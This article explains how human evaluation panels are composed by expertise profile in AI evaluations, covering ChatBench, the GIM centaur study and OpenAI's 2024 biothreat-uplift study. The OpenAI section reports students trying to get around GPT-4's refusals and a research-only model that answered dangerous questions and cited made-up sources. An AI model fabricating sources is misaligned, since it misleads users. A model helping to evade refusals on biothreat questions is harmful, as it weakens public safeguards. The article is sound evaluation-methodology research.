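# Mixing expertise profiles in human evaluation panels: STEM PhDs, STEM undergraduates and non-STEM participants working with model assistance

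## What an evaluation panel measures and why its members' backgrounds are fixed in advance

Researchers who test AI systems often recruit a panel, the group of people who take part in one evaluation. To join, each person must match a profile, which is a background such as "STEM PhD" (a doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics). Some panels take the same test as the model, with or without a model's help, while others judge answers. Training affects how well people do either task, so the choice of profiles can change the result. Two papers' figures for "human performance" may therefore come from people with very different backgrounds.

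Suppose a chemistry PhD, a chemistry undergraduate and a history undergraduate each get the same chatbot and the same introductory chemistry question, which asks for the pH of hydrochloric acid at 10⁻⁸ moles per litre and 25 °C. The textbook formula (minus the logarithm of the hydrogen-ion concentration) gives 8 if one counts only the acid's own ions. That is impossible, because a pH of 8 is alkaline and diluting an acid cannot turn it into a base. At this concentration, water supplies most of the hydrogen ions, and the correct pH is about 6.98.

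If the chatbot replies 6.98, all three people can copy it and get full marks, and the panel has in effect measured the chatbot three times. If it replies 8, the PhD will probably reject the answer, the chemistry undergraduate may or may not remember why it is wrong, and the history undergraduate has little reason to object. The gap between the profiles therefore depends partly on how often the chatbot is wrong, so the same three people could score identically with one chatbot and very differently with another. Whose score counts as "the human score" depends on what the score is for.

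### Answering and judging

A participant is a person who answers the questions. An answer is model-assisted if the participant could consult a language model while working on it. A rater judges answers that someone or something else wrote.

Suppose a history student submits a chatbot's correct answer, 6.98, without understanding it. The score is legitimate if the aim is to find out what such a person can produce with a chatbot, because the student's lack of knowledge is part of what the test measures. If the same student is a rater, they have to judge which of two answers is right: 8, with a tidy one-line derivation, or 6.98, with a quadratic equation. The tidy derivation looks better, so a student who doesn't understand the problem may choose 8 and introduce an error into someone else's score.

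A rater who has a reference answer doesn't need to know chemistry to check that 6.98 matches 6.98, but whoever wrote the answer key needed to know it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, covers both graders and answer keys. Developers who follow it state their human graders' qualifications by field ("microbiology PhD"), who wrote the answer key or scoring criteria, and whether anyone checked that material. The same concern applies when a language model, called an LLM judge, scores answers against a reference answer or a list of criteria. Developers then disclose whether they compared its grades with those of human experts, and how closely the two matched.

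Researchers also look at inter-rater agreement, which is how often or how closely raters' judgements of the same answer match. Low agreement suggests that the criteria are vague or the subject is contested. High agreement is weaker evidence than it appears when the raters lack the relevant training, because they can agree on a wrong answer, as when two history students both accept 8.

### Three aims

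Many evaluations try to estimate what typical users achieve. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) recruited 650 online workers through Prolific and gave them multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People answered some questions alone and others with one of two chatbots, GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The researchers also tested each chatbot alone. On the mathematics questions, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. When the chatbots worked alone, GPT-4o scored 25 percentage points higher than Llama-3.1-8b on average. The gap shrank to 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot, and to 5 when they first tried the question themselves. Users made questions more ambiguous than the benchmark did, but they sometimes caught the chatbots' mistakes, which were more common with Llama-3.1-8b.

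Both of those models date from 2024 and newer ones have overtaken them, so the size of the gaps may not carry over. The study still shows why panelists' backgrounds matter. A panel of physicists could not have produced these numbers, because Chang and colleagues were partly measuring how ordinary people prompt. For this aim, the panelists' backgrounds should match those of the real users. Often that means mostly generalists, educated people without training in the field of the question, and the natural figure to report is an average.

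Estimating what the most capable people can achieve requires almost the opposite recruitment. For *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design and interpret research experiments, the researchers hired 24 people with research experience directly related to the tasks. They paid each person to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field and writing a short literature review before starting. At least two experts then attempted each task, with the same computing and time budgets and the same AI model to write code, but without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The best human attempt at each task served as the baseline. This is sensible for testing whether a model has passed the best available people, but the best result tends to improve as more people try, so a baseline from two attempts isn't directly comparable to one from twenty.

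The remaining aim is to establish whether answers are right, which is the job of raters or of the people who write and check the answer key. If the answers are technical, these people have to be experts with training in the field of the specific question. Sometimes correctness is only part of what the evaluators want to know. According to *A Framework for Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare* (2024), a literature review, researchers who evaluate tools for clinicians mostly recruit raters within their own institution and report their specialty and years of experience. For tools that patients will use, they can widen the panel to lay people. In one of the reviewed studies, five people without a medical background rated how helpful and actionable a model's responses were, in addition to expert raters. Patients are good judges of whether they could follow a piece of advice,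 but a pharmacist should check whether the dose is correct.

A single panel can serve more than one of these aims only if its results can be separated by members' backgrounds. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) recruited equal numbers of STEM PhDs, STEM undergraduates and non-STEM undergraduates to answer questions with a language model's help. A plain average over such a panel describes a population that is one-third STEM PhDs, and no such population of users exists.

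### Baselines, uplift and two kinds of variation

A human baseline is the score of a defined group of people on a test, against which researchers compare a model. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) describes common pitfalls in comparing people with machine-learning systems, which can include not reporting how many people were tested or how expert they were at the task. Labels also vary between studies. A novice is a participant recruited for lacking training in the tested field, and a worked example in *STREAM (ChemBio)* sets the limit at "no more than a STEM undergraduate degree". The STEM undergraduate, a novice in that example, is the middle of three profiles in GIM.

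Uplift is the gain in a person's performance from having a model, measured against similar people without it. If history undergraduates with a chatbot answer 70% of a set of chemistry questions correctly, and similar undergraduates without one answer 40% correctly, the uplift is 30 percentage points. Calculating it requires scores from both groups. Uplift can also be negative, as when a chemist who would have correctly answered 6.98 defers to a chatbot's wrong answer of 8. For this reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises against using "uplift" as a main label, because the word presupposes improvement, and prefers the neutral "treatment effect". The word is also ambiguous, since OpenAI has used it for changes in performance from one model version to the next.

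Averages hide how much people differ, and the differences come from several sources. Suppose ten history undergraduates each answer the same twenty questions with the same chatbot. A simple way to take any one result apart is

score = profile average + person + question + remainder.

The "person" term is how far this student's underlying ability on the task lies above or below the average for her profile. She may, for example, write clearer prompts or check the chatbot's replies. Between-person variance is how much this ability differs among people of the same profile. The "question" term accounts for some questions being easier than others. Residual variance is the variation left in single answers after accounting for the person and the question. It arises, for example, when a careful student misreads an easy question or the chatbot happens to give one user a worse reply than another.

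Giving each person more questions averages out the remaining variance, but only adding more people reduces the variance that comes from who happened to join. If two PhDs answer a thousand questions each, the results will describe those two people precisely but reveal little about PhDs in general.

### What "STEM PhD" stands for

Recruiters ask for STEM PhDs because they want people likely to know the answer, but the degree is only a proxy for that. An astrophysicist, an ecologist and a topologist all qualify. On the acid question, a second-year chemistry student who saw the exercise last month might well beat a PhD chemist who has spent ten years simulating polymers. PhDs in a question's field do so much better than PhDs outside it that GPQA, a well-known test of graduate-level science questions, relies on the difference.

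Some teams therefore consider more than a person's degree. For *SciPredict* (2026), a test of whether language models can predict the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences, 74.4% of the people in the human baseline held doctorates. The researchers still matched each person's expertise to the subfields of the tasks, to measure expert reasoning and avoid "domain mismatch". They put the remaining quarter, who had master's or bachelor's degrees, in the same expert group, so the fit between person and question mattered more to the design than the degree.

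A degree is an even weaker proxy for ability when participants work with a chatbot. A PhD may bring a habit of checking claims, which could carry over to unfamiliar subjects, but a degree does not certify skill with chatbots. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* names familiarity with AI and domain expertise as the two characteristics most likely to change how much a model affects a person. It recommends measuring both before assigning anyone to a condition, using a short performance test alongside self-reports. Such a test is closer to what recruiters care about than a degree is. Degrees remain popular, presumably because they are easy to verify and participants already have them when the study begins.

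### Why profiles come before recruitment

If a team recruits whoever responds to an advertisement and describes them afterwards, its sample doesn't represent any defined population. Readers can't tell who a result applies to when participants are labelled only as "users" or "workers". The same guidelines ask researchers to define the population by expertise and AI experience, justify that choice, and report how well the participants they recruited match it.

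Open recruitment also tends to bring in whoever is easiest to find, usually students. A team comparing PhDs with undergraduates therefore has to reserve places for PhDs, and more of them than it might expect. The guidelines give a rule of thumb that testing whether a model helps one group more than another takes about four times as many people as testing whether it helps at all. In one of the document's examples, a study large enough to detect a moderate overall effect has only a 10% chance of detecting a plausible difference between novices and experts, so a null result would be very weak evidence that the two groups benefit equally.

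*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) puts understanding how uplift comes about and how different people interact with AI systems ahead of statistical power, and it holds that there is no objective way to determine the best study size. This is reasonable for research that closely observes people at a laboratory bench. Even there, the paper favours larger studies, other things being equal, and recommends recording each participant's characteristics. A small panel can show how a PhD and an undergraduate work with a chatbot, but not whether PhDs in general score higher.

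Written criteria also give recruiters something to check, though checking can take a lot of work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study of whether a model helps non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks, set both a minimum and a maximum for what a non-expert could know. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people, and over 2,000 registered and completed a survey about their degree status, relevant coursework and experience with language models. The team then vetted every registrant by hand and ended up with 527 usable "red teams", its term for the units that attempted the tasks. The maximum is harder to check because, while a diploma proves that someone studied microbiology, no document proves that someone did not. A novice profile therefore relies more on what people say about themselves.

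The last reason to fix profiles in advance is to keep a team from choosing its subgroups after seeing the scores. Without fixed profiles, a team with sixty participants can sort them by degree, subject, age or years of programming until some division shows a striking gap, then present that division as the one it had planned to test. With 12 outcomes and 4 subgroups there are 48 comparisons, and at the usual threshold of one false alarm in twenty, two or three can be expected to look significant even if there are no real differences. Researchers can still explore their data, provided they label the analysis as exploratory and treat any findings as hypotheses for the next panel.

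Grouping people by the scores themselves is the extreme case. Patel and colleagues reported a "Top" group of 15 participants, whom they chose for their high scores from the 195 they retained. Such a group scores well because of how it was chosen, and some members are in it through luck, so its average would probably fall on a new set of questions.

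## The GIM study: three profiles answering with a language model

The Grounded Integration Measure (GIM) contains 820 problems for testing language models. Patel and colleagues, who work at Meta Superintelligence Labs, wanted problems that are hard because they require several kinds of thinking at once, rather than rare knowledge. In one, a historian shares a letter dated 4 October 1955 and asks where and when the meeting it mentions took place. The letterhead includes a ZIP code, which the United States only introduced in 1963. The letter is probably a forgery, so the right response is to point that out instead of looking for the building. Four leading models averaged 0.48 out of 1 on this problem.

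Specialists in fields such as mathematics, law and medicine wrote the problems. Their guidelines were to avoid obscure facts and very deep expertise, and to make each problem hard enough that at least two of three leading models would fail it. On the acid question, a chemist's training only made a difference when the chatbot got the pH wrong. GIM consists largely of problems that chatbots tend to get wrong, so people who answer them with a chatbot should have plenty of mistakes to catch, and differences in what they know are more likely to show in their answers than on an ordinary test.

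### The protocol

Patel and colleagues call the human part of their work a "centaur" study, meaning that people worked with AI. Labelbox, a company that supplies data and annotators to AI developers, recruited the participants and checked their credentials. The Meta team then approved each participant before they saw any problems.

There were three profiles:

- A STEM PhD was someone "currently enrolled in or graduated from a PhD program in a STEM field", with deep knowledge of one STEM discipline.
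- A STEM undergraduate was currently studying for an undergraduate degree in a STEM field and had a foundational understanding of STEM principles.
- A non-STEM undergraduate was currently studying for an undergraduate degree in any other field. The team wanted these participants for their general knowledge and critical thinking.

The first profile, STEM PhDs, includes doctoral students as well as people who already hold a doctorate. A participant in this group could be a student in her first month, who may have been a STEM undergraduate the previous summer, or a professor who finished a doctorate thirty years ago.

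The team divided the 820 problems into 41 batches of 20 and gave each batch to six people, two from each profile. Each person worked on only one batch, so the study required 246 people, 82 per profile. Because every batch had the same mix of profiles, a harder batch should not put one profile at a disadvantage.

Participants had five hours for the whole batch, or 15 minutes per problem, including research, using the model, writing and submitting. They all had reliable access to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and could also use other language models, Google Search, books or anything else they had. They were told to check what the model wrote and edit it where necessary. They could copy a model's answer, especially when time was short, but were supposed to treat this as a fallback.

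Participants also had to list the kinds of resources they used, such as "Google Search" or "Other LLMs", but only once for the whole batch, so the lists can't show which answers they copied or which model wrote them. If a history student got a difficult logic problem right, she may have worked it out, corrected Gemini's attempt or pasted in a stronger model's reply.

Patel and colleagues kept 195 of the 246 participants. Some of the other 51 misunderstood the task and commented on the model or the question instead of answering. Others wrote very little, such as a single word, or left their answers blank.

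The study excluded one participant in five, which is a lot. Dropping people who reviewed the questions instead of answering them is easy to defend, because they didn't attempt the task. Very short answers are harder to justify excluding, because the judges compare submissions with an exact answer for 292 of the 820 problems, and a single word or number could sometimes be correct. People who give up are also part of the result if the aim is to find out what a population achieves with a chatbot. The team noticed these patterns while scoring, so it wasn't applying a rule set in advance. The exclusions probably raised the average, since most of the discarded submissions would have earned few marks.

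### From an answer to an ability score

Participants in GIM only answered questions. Five LLM judges scored their answers: Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-5.4 Mini and three Google models (Gemma 4 31B, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash). The same judges scored the answers of models working alone.

For 528 of the problems, the judges work through a list of criteria, typically about six. A judge gives each criterion a score between 0 and 1 and rates its confidence in that score on the same scale. The score for the whole answer is the average of score times confidence. If a judge gives full marks on every criterion with a confidence of 0.9, the answer gets 0.9. Low confidence therefore lowers any score above 0 but leaves a score of 0 unchanged.

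Many criteria give credit for the working as well as the conclusion. For example, one problem is a variant of the puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, with weight limits and a dove that provides lift. The correct answer is three crossings, and the four criteria are ruling out one crossing, ruling out two, showing how three would work, and concluding that the answer is three. A participant who writes only "three" meets one criterion and scores about 0.25. A chatbot usually explains its reasoning without being asked. The instructions to participants called for accurate final answers and did not mention showing the working, so people in a hurry could lose marks on problems they had solved.

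The next step turns each score *p* into a number without a ceiling or floor. The team first squeezes *p* slightly, to *p′* = 0.998*p* + 0.001, so that it never equals exactly 0 or 1, and then takes the logit:

*y* = ln(*p′* / (1 − *p′*)).

Half marks give *y* = 0, a score of 0.85 gives about 1.7, and a perfect score gives about 6.9. A score of zero gives −6.9. The team then fits a model from item response theory, a branch of statistics that grew out of educational testing and estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together:

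*y* = *a*(θ − *b*) + γ + error.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *y* is the logit score of one test-taker on one problem from one judge.
- θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, which is the figure GIM reports. A test-taker can be a model at a particular "thinking level", which sets how much it reasons before answering, or a whole group of people whose answers the team pools.
- *b* is the problem's difficulty. A test-taker whose ability equals *b* should get about half marks from a judge of average leniency.
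- *a* is the problem's discrimination, which is always positive. The larger it is, the faster the expected *y* rises with ability, and the better the problem separates strong test-takers from weak ones.
- γ (gamma) is the judge's leniency. The five values add up to zero and run from +0.56 for Gemini 3 Flash to −0.54 for Claude 4.5 Haiku.
- The error is whatever remains. The team assumes that it follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and the same variance everywhere.

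Once the problems and judges are calibrated, each answer implies an ability of *b* + (*y* − γ)/*a*. The published θ is the average of these values weighted by *a*², so problems that discriminate well count for more. Unlike a plain average of scores, θ doesn't penalise participants for getting a hard batch, because *b* accounts for the difficulty.

Single answers are very noisy on this scale. The standard deviation of the error is 2.24, while the whole leaderboard covers only about 3 units of θ. Models still get precise scores, with a reported 95% interval of about ±0.05 for most models, because each model answers 820 problems, nearly always five times each.

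The intervals for groups of people are wider, but probably still too narrow. The standard error formula adds up information over problems and judges but has no term for the person who wrote the answer. The intervals therefore leave out between-person variance, and so much of the uncertainty about how the results would change with a different 195 people.

Each judge also has only one γ for all test-takers, so γ corrects for a judge that is generous to everyone but not for one that marks people's short, informal answers more harshly than a chatbot's tidy paragraphs.

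### Results for people and models

These results are from the August 2026 version of the paper. The right-hand column gives the typical score that each θ implies on a problem with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, marked by a judge of average leniency.

| Test-taker | Ability score θ | Typical score on such a problem |
|---|---|---|
| All 195 retained participants, with AI | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, depending on thinking level | 1.03 to 1.47 | 0.74 to 0.81 |
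| Best model alone | 1.63 | 0.84 |
| Top 15 participants, with AI | 1.73 | 0.85 |

On average, participants did much worse than the model available to them. A participant who pasted in every reply from Gemini 3.1 Pro would probably have scored at least 1.03, if their version of the model performed like the ones the team tested. This goes further than the ChatBench result, where people using GPT-4o scored lower than GPT-4o alone on mathematics.

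Some participants may have replaced a correct reply from Gemini with a wrong one, but others may have run out of time or cut a full explanation down to its last line. A participant who reads a page of correct reasoning and submits only the conclusion has understood the problem and can still lose most of the marks. The results therefore don't show that people made Gemini's answers worse by thinking about them. Researchers would need to compare the model's replies with what participants submitted to find out how often each explanation applies.

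The results don't measure uplift either, because nobody answered the problems without a model. Without Gemini, participants might have scored far below 0.13, which would mean it helped them a great deal, or they might have scored about the same.

Patel and colleagues describe the study as a pilot and advise against reading it as a direct comparison between people and models. They think 15 minutes was too short for typical participants to consult a model, validate its output and edit it consistently. The top group is also small, and the study can't distinguish participants who chose the best of several model-written answers from those who supplied reasoning the models lacked. They suggest a follow-up in which participants may only choose among the models' answers. If these participants did as well as those who could also write their own, human reasoning would add little beyond good selection.

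This distinction matters for the choice of profiles because people can often recognise a good answer without being able to produce it. A non-STEM undergraduate might nearly match a PhD at choosing between answers but fall well behind when every available answer is wrong. Participants could also use models other than Gemini, so a top participant who beat Gemini's 1.47 may have done so by using a stronger model.

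The comparison between the top group and the best model has further weaknesses. Fifteen people with 20 problems each should have produced 300 answers, but the published score is based on 231, covering 189 different problems. Elsewhere, the paper gives the count as 267. GIM's scoring treats missing answers as missing rather than as zeros. That makes sense when a model's server fails, because the failure is unrelated to the model's ability, but a person may leave a problem blank because she can't solve it. The value of *b* adjusts for problems that are hard for everyone, but not for those she skipped because they were hard for her in particular.

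The number of answers per problem also differs. The team averages a model's five attempts at a problem before taking the logit. If four of the five are right and one is wrong, with no partial credit, the average is 0.8, which gives *y* = 1.4. Taking the logit of each attempt separately would give 6.9 four times and −6.9 once, for an average of 4.1. The top group supplied only about 1.2 answers per problem, so most of its scores were not averaged before the logit, which could push its θ up. The effect may be modest, since when the team rescored models on single attempts, the results were typically within about 0.05 of the model's average, and at most about 0.30 away. But the top group's lead over the best model is only 0.10.

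### Why the May figures differ

In the May 2026 version of the paper, the retained participants as a group scored 0.11 and the top group scored 2.26. The top group's score fell to 1.73 in the August version because the scale changed and the marking went from one judge to five, not because anyone performed worse. Both sets of figures come from the same 195 participants and the same top 15.

The scale can move because ability has no natural zero or unit in this kind of model. Adding 1 to every θ and every *b* leaves the difference θ − *b*, and therefore every prediction, the same. Doubling every θ and *b* while halving every *a* also leaves the predictions unchanged. The fitting procedure has to set a zero and a unit, and these can shift when the data change. Patel and colleagues fitted the May scale to more than 200,000 pairs of problems and responses from 28 models, then refitted it for August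 to the scores of all five judges. A θ of 2.26 in May and one of 1.73 in August are therefore on different scales, and only comparisons within one version are safe.

### The missing breakdown by profile

Patel and colleagues recruited equal numbers of participants from three profiles, but both versions of the paper pool the profiles in the human results, giving one θ for all retained participants and one for the top 15. Neither version reports how many of the 51 excluded participants came from each profile, or which profiles the top 15 belong to.

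The materials that the team lists for release don't include participants' answers or profiles. They are the 615 public problems, the fitted values for problems and judges, the evaluation code and the scoring tool. Each problem's entry holds its text, labels, reference answer, criteria, reasoning, sources and attachments. Labelbox, in its own account of the project, describes producing the problems and criteria but doesn't mention the participants.

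The published results therefore don't show whether STEM PhDs did better than undergraduates, or by how much. The mix of profiles behind the 0.13 is also uncertain. Each profile started with 82 people, and 51 people were excluded in total, so a given profile could make up anywhere from 16% of the retained group (31 people), if all the exclusions came from it, to 42%, if none did.

The missing exclusion counts would matter even if the team published a θ for each profile. Suppose that 35 of the 51 excluded people were non-STEM undergraduates. The 47 who remained would be those who understood the instructions and kept going for five hours, while the other two profiles would have kept nearly everyone. A comparison would then overstate the non-STEM average. Publishing an ability score and an exclusion count for each profile would resolve most of this problem without revealing any individual's answers.

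### What three profiles can separate

The profiles combine two characteristics, field and level of study, which makes four possible groups. GIM has three of them.

| | Undergraduate | PhD |
|---|---|---|
| STEM | 82 recruited | 82 recruited |
| Non-STEM | 82 recruited | none |

Comparing STEM undergraduates with non-STEM undergraduates isolates the effect of field, because both groups are at the same level. Comparing STEM PhDs with STEM undergraduates isolates the effect of level, though only within STEM. STEM PhDs and non-STEM undergraduates differ in both field and level, so comparing them would probably produce the largest gap but wouldn't show how much of it came from each.

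Without non-STEM PhDs, one can't tell whether doctoral training helps in general or only in combination with a scientific background. Suppose, with invented numbers, that STEM PhDs average 0.70 on a 0–1 score, STEM undergraduates 0.60 and non-STEM undergraduates 0.55. If the effects of field and level simply add up, non-STEM PhDs would average 0.65. They might reach 0.70 or more if the benefit comes from the habit of checking sources, which any good doctorate teaches, or stay close to 0.55 if it comes from knowing more science. The three averages are consistent with all of these possibilities.

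Excluding non-STEM PhDs from the panel is a real loss for this benchmark. One problem includes a letter dated 1955 with a ZIP code on it, and the person most likely to notice is a historian who works with American documents. Other problems involve editing a travel article, explaining an idea to five different audiences or keeping track of who said what in a long story. A doctorate in literature or law might help with those at least as much as one in physics.

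Even the two clean comparisons isolate field and level only loosely, because people aren't randomly assigned to degrees. PhDs are older on average than undergraduates and may have more or less practice with chatbots. PhDs who accept five hours of paid online work may also differ from those who don't. These differences matter for any claim that the degree itself caused the gap, but not for describing what each profile achieves.

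Patel and colleagues hold that their problems depend on broadly accessible knowledge, so a failure mostly reflects poor reasoning rather than a lack of expertise. They support this mainly with the guidelines they gave the problem writers. Comparing scores by profile would also test whether the writers managed to produce problems of this kind.

One of the published examples shows why that is worth testing. The user, a doctoral student in polymer chemistry, wants to tell a friend about his trouble synthesising block copolymers in the presence of oxygen. The friend turned down a PhD in the same subject to become a coal miner. The answer should be written for someone who knows the chemistry, and it loses marks if it dwells on the basics. Patel and colleagues see the difficulty as entirely social, and most people could probably infer that the friend knows chemistry. But a history student would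 still have to work out which parts of Gemini's draft are basic to a polymer chemist, which a chemist would already know.

A comparison of the three profiles' scores would be hard to interpret. Equal scores could mean that the problems need no special knowledge, or that they do and Gemini supplied it to everyone. Unequal scores could come from differences in reasoning, effort or practice with chatbots.

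A better test would use the labels that GIM's writers attached to each problem, such as "chemistry", "biology" and "spatial". If specialist knowledge matters, STEM undergraduates should lead non-STEM undergraduates by more on problems with scientific labels than on the rest. If the lead were 0.08 on scientific problems and 0.07 elsewhere, STEM students would be slightly better overall and the subject would make hardly any difference, as Patel and colleagues claim. A lead of 0.15 on scientific problems and 0.02 elsewhere would count against that claim. Subtracting one lead from the other removes any general advantage that STEM students have, such as greater patience with puzzles. However, this test needs more data than a simple comparison between profiles, for which the study's design could probably detect only gaps of about 0.07 or more.

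### How much of the top group's lead is luck

Patel and colleagues read the top group's 1.73 as a "suggestive existence proof" that the right people using leading models can do better than the models alone. But the team used the same answers to pick these 15 people and to calculate their score, so part of the 1.73 is probably luck.

An example with assumed values shows how much this can matter. Take a plain 0–1 score and suppose that people's underlying ability has a standard deviation of 0.12. Single answers vary around a person's ability with a standard deviation of 0.40, and everyone gives 20 answers. The standard deviation of people's observed averages is then

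√(0.12² + 0.40²/20) = √(0.0144 + 0.0080) ≈ 0.15.

The top 15 of 195 people make up the top 7.7%. In a normal distribution, the top 7.7% average about 1.88 standard deviations above the mean, so this group's average would be 1.88 × 0.15 ≈ 0.28 above the overall average.

Differences in ability account for 0.0144 of the total variance of 0.0224, or 64%. On average, the same share of the top group's 0.28 lead comes from ability, which is about 0.18. The remaining 0.10 comes from luck in getting problems that suited them or good replies from Gemini. On 20 new problems, the group would still beat the average, but by only about 0.18.

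The result depends on the assumptions. If the standard deviation in ability were 0.06 instead of 0.12, the top group would lead by about 0.20, and 0.14 of that would be luck. Missing answers also increase the part due to luck. The top 15 have 231 usable answers in total, about 15 each. If everyone had that many, luck would account for about 0.12 of the lead in the original example. GIM's data could replace these assumed values with estimates, since every batch had two people from each profile working on the same problems.

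A little luck would be enough to change the ranking in GIM. The top group leads the full group of participants by 1.60 on the θ scale and the best model by 0.10. If luck accounts for more than about 6% of the 1.60 lead, the top group would fall below the best model on new problems. In the first example, luck made up 36% of the lead. The same share here would bring the top group down to about 1.16, within the range of Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, though this estimate is rough because the logit stretches the ends of the scale. The best model was also chosen after the fact, but its score is based on 820 problems, so luck can't have helped it nearly as much.

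It isn't entirely clear how Patel and colleagues chose the 15 people. The main text describes them as the participants with the highest individual θ, but the appendix describes them as those with the highest average raw score. Both descriptions can be right only if the two rankings have the same top 15. Raw scores aren't adjusted for difficulty, so ranking by them makes someone with an easy batch more likely to be chosen. If the average scores of the 820 problems had a standard deviation of 0.3, the average for a random batch of 20 would have a standard deviation of about 0.07, more than half the assumed spread in people's ability. According to the appendix, the top 15 didn't change when the team moved from one judge to five.

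Patel and colleagues could remove most of the luck from the top 15's score without recruiting anyone new, by choosing the 15 using ten of each person's problems and calculating the group's θ from the other ten. The score would be less precise, but luck on the first ten problems would no longer affect it. Publishing the profiles of those 15 people would also show whether the strongest participants were mostly PhDs. If profile made no difference and the exclusions were spread evenly across profiles, about five people should come from each profile.

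## OpenAI's 2024 biology study: PhD experts and students, each with and without GPT-4

Everyone in GIM had a model, so its results can't show what the model added. OpenAI's older study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), tested whether GPT-4 helped people find information relevant to creating biological threats, beyond what they could find on the internet. It included PhD experts and students, each with and without GPT-4, so readers can calculate the gain for each profile and compare the two. Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4, but the study's design is still useful here.

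### Two profiles and two conditions

The researchers recruited 100 people. Half were biology experts with a PhD and professional laboratory experience. The other half were "student-level" participants, who needed at least one university course in biology. Because of the subject, everyone also had to be a US citizen or permanent resident, pass a criminal background check and sign a confidentiality agreement. The researchers then randomly split each profile in two:

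| | Internet only | Internet and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 25 people | 25 people, with a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions |
| Students | 25 people | 25 people, with the standard version |

Random assignment makes the comparison between working with and without GPT-4 fair within each expertise level. Apart from chance differences, the 25 experts with GPT-4 differ from the 25 without it only in their access to the model. Expertise was not randomly assigned, so comparisons between experts and students are weaker.

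People in the internet-only groups could be disqualified for using any generative AI, including the AI features of search engines. That rule has become harder to apply, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that search engines with built-in AI can expose a control group to generative AI. People in the other groups did not have to use GPT-4, and a small but noticeable share of them chose not to. The study therefore measured the effect of having access to a model, which may be smaller than the effect of using it.

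The students were more educated and experienced than the researchers had expected, with a median age of 25. The entry requirement was a minimum of one university course, which did not exclude people who had taken many more. The researchers declined to draw strong conclusions about students in general or about how the students compared with the experts. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a later review, nevertheless lists the group as 50 undergraduates.

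### The two profiles used different models

The experts with GPT-4 used a research-only version that answered dangerous questions directly. For security reasons, OpenAI gave the students with GPT-4 the equivalent of the public model instead, which could refuse such questions. Some students spent a good deal of their time trying to get around the refusals.

This is a confound. If experts gained more from GPT-4 than students did, the results can't separate the effect of their training from that of their less restricted model. The researchers tried to measure how often refusals got in the way, but their two methods gave different results. A keyword search flagged about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. When the researchers used GPT-4 to look for refusals and errors, they found 28 affected responses among students and 17 among experts. Both methods also picked up some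 technical faults.

The research-only model also wrote longer lists (18 items against 10 in one example) and cited sources more readily, including some it had made up. Longer lists could easily raise a completeness score, regardless of the participant's expertise.

The students had an advantage too, since around half of them used language models every day and very few of the experts did. OpenAI argued that the research-only model partly made up for this, because experts didn't need tricks for avoiding refusals. But nobody knows whether the two differences cancelled out, so the profiles may not be comparable. The researchers found no effect of earlier experience on accuracy, though the groups were too small to rule one out.

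OpenAI fixed this part of the design in a follow-up described in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which randomly assigned both experts and novices to use the internet, the standard GPT-4o or a research-only GPT-4o. With these six groups, researchers can compare experts and novices who used the same model and see how much refusals hinder each profile.

### How experts scored the answers

Biosecurity specialists at Gryphon Scientific wrote five research tasks, one for each broad stage of creating a biological threat. Every participant received all five in random order. Each task concerned a different agent and process, so that the answers wouldn't together form a plan for any particular weapon. Participants had five hours in total, and all but two of the 100 finished.

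Gryphon also wrote detailed scoring criteria. One of its experts, who had a PhD in virology and more than ten years' experience in assessing such threats, scored the answers from 1 to 10 each for accuracy, completeness and innovation. A second outside expert confirmed the scores, and a language model also checked them. Because the second expert confirmed existing scores rather than producing independent ones, this procedure catches mistakes but doesn't measure inter-rater agreement.

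The human graders didn't know which participants had used GPT-4, but they may sometimes have guessed, because people with the model tended to write longer answers with more relevant details. OpenAI notes that people searching the web don't always write down every detail they find, so some of the gain in completeness may come from GPT-4's wordiness. GIM's participants could similarly lose marks for leaving out their working.

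The accuracy score gave participants who missed a preliminary step no credit for the more advanced steps that depended on it. The reasoning was that someone who fails at a basic step can't succeed at the later ones. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objected that a person who makes one early mistake and gets everything else right can score about the same as someone who gets nothing right.

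The rule could also make experts appear to gain more. Suppose a task has five steps in sequence, and everyone learns step 3 from GPT-4. An expert who already knew steps 1 and 2 goes from two credited steps to three. A student who knew step 2 but not step 1 stays at zero, despite having learned the same step. The rule is better suited to judging whether someone could complete a process than how much they learned.

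### The gains for each profile

Both profiles did somewhat better with GPT-4, on average:

| | Experts' gain | Students' gain | Difference between the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 points | 0.25 points | 0.63 points |
| Completeness | 0.82 points | 0.41 points | 0.41 points |

Innovation scores were low in all groups. GPT-4 didn't save people time or change how difficult they found the tasks.

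The larger gain for experts (0.88, against 0.25 for students) doesn't establish that experts benefit more, because each figure comes from two groups of 25 people and would change with a different 100 participants. It is plausible that they do, though. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that users with some university training in biology can ask more precise questions than novices and are better at evaluating the replies. In a small sample of conversations, OpenAI found that the experts asked more detailed questions.

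The size of that uncertainty is the standard error, which is roughly how much a figure would vary if one repeated the study with new people. The claim that profile changes uplift depends on the difference between the gains, which statisticians call an interaction:

difference = (experts with GPT-4 − experts without) − (students with GPT-4 − students without) = 0.88 − 0.25 = 0.63.

Four averages go into this figure, so it picks up the uncertainty of both gains:

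standard error of the difference = √(SE²experts + SE²students).

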